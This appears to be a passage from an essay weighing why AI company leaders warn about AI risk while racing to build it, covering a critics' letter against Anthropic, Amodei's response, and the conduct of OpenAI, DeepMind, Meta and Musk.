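Critics say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center added in its announcement that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

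The signatories are a strange mixture. They include Tegmark, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze signed too. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

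The signatories could not have agreed on a ban, because Verdon presumably objects to Anthropic's wish to restrict AI, while PauseAI objects to its building AI at all. Their agreement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but weak evidence about what anyone should do instead. Some also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

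It is fair to say that Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published its new safety policy and explained why it had dropped the promise to pause. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That standard would let a company avoid criticism by never warning anyone.

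Anthropic does not seem to have replied directly. Its closest response was Amodei's reply that October to Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, who had made nine similar charges. They included $500 billion in computing deals, the weaker safety policy, the leaked bill, and a letter to Congress that played down the Claude break-ins and that Anthropic later partly retracted. Amodei agreed that some of these were mistakes.

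He answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese companies, and put strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models. It had also clashed with the Pentagon, which wanted it to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices were expensive, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even so, a company that cared only about its image would probably have found cheaper ways to improve it.

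Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, offered a different explanation. In a statement quoted by Constantin, he said that the signatories disagreed about almost everything else but all saw a risk in any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This accusation of self-deception fits many of the facts that are hard to square with the other explanations. Anthropic's leaders could be afraid, make real sacrifices and still keep concluding that the world needs Anthropic to be in front. The accusation is hard to test because people who deceive themselves feel sincere. A decision that lost Anthropic its lead would be evidence against it, but the six-week training delay the company announced that month is at most a small step in that direction.

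### Applying the explanations to each company

Amodei's own account fits Anthropic better than the cruder accusations do, because it explains both the early warnings and the growing requests for regulation. Competition explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the company's reputation for safety gives it a commercial reason to keep thinking of itself as the responsible developer.

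Different explanations fit OpenAI's conduct at different times. Altman's 2015 warning was probably sincere, though some critics think he used fear to win support for OpenAI and stopped when it was no longer useful. His rejection of government approval in 2025 is hard to explain if OpenAI was trapped by competition, since requiring approval would have restrained his rivals too. Either a lower estimate of the risk or commercial interest would explain it. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has asked for binding rules on everyone, which is what a company trapped by competition would be expected to do.

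Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would probably support a pause if every major company joined, which fits Tegmark's explanation well. The marketing explanation fits DeepMind badly, because his co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview, when the company was a new startup with no product. Hassabis also answers to Google, whose chief executive did not sign the extinction-risk statement, so his employer may limit him as much as his competitors do.

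Meta had almost no gap to explain until 2026, because its leaders had never signed the warning. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his fears, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Alexandr Wang's warnings about losing control of superintelligence are new, and it is too early to know whether they will change what Meta builds.

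Musk's conduct is the hardest to explain. He warned about AI before he had AI products to sell, signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, which suggests he is sincere. Competition would explain why he builds AI anyway, but not why he didn't sign the statements on extinction risk and superintelligence. He may have given up on stopping AI development. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."
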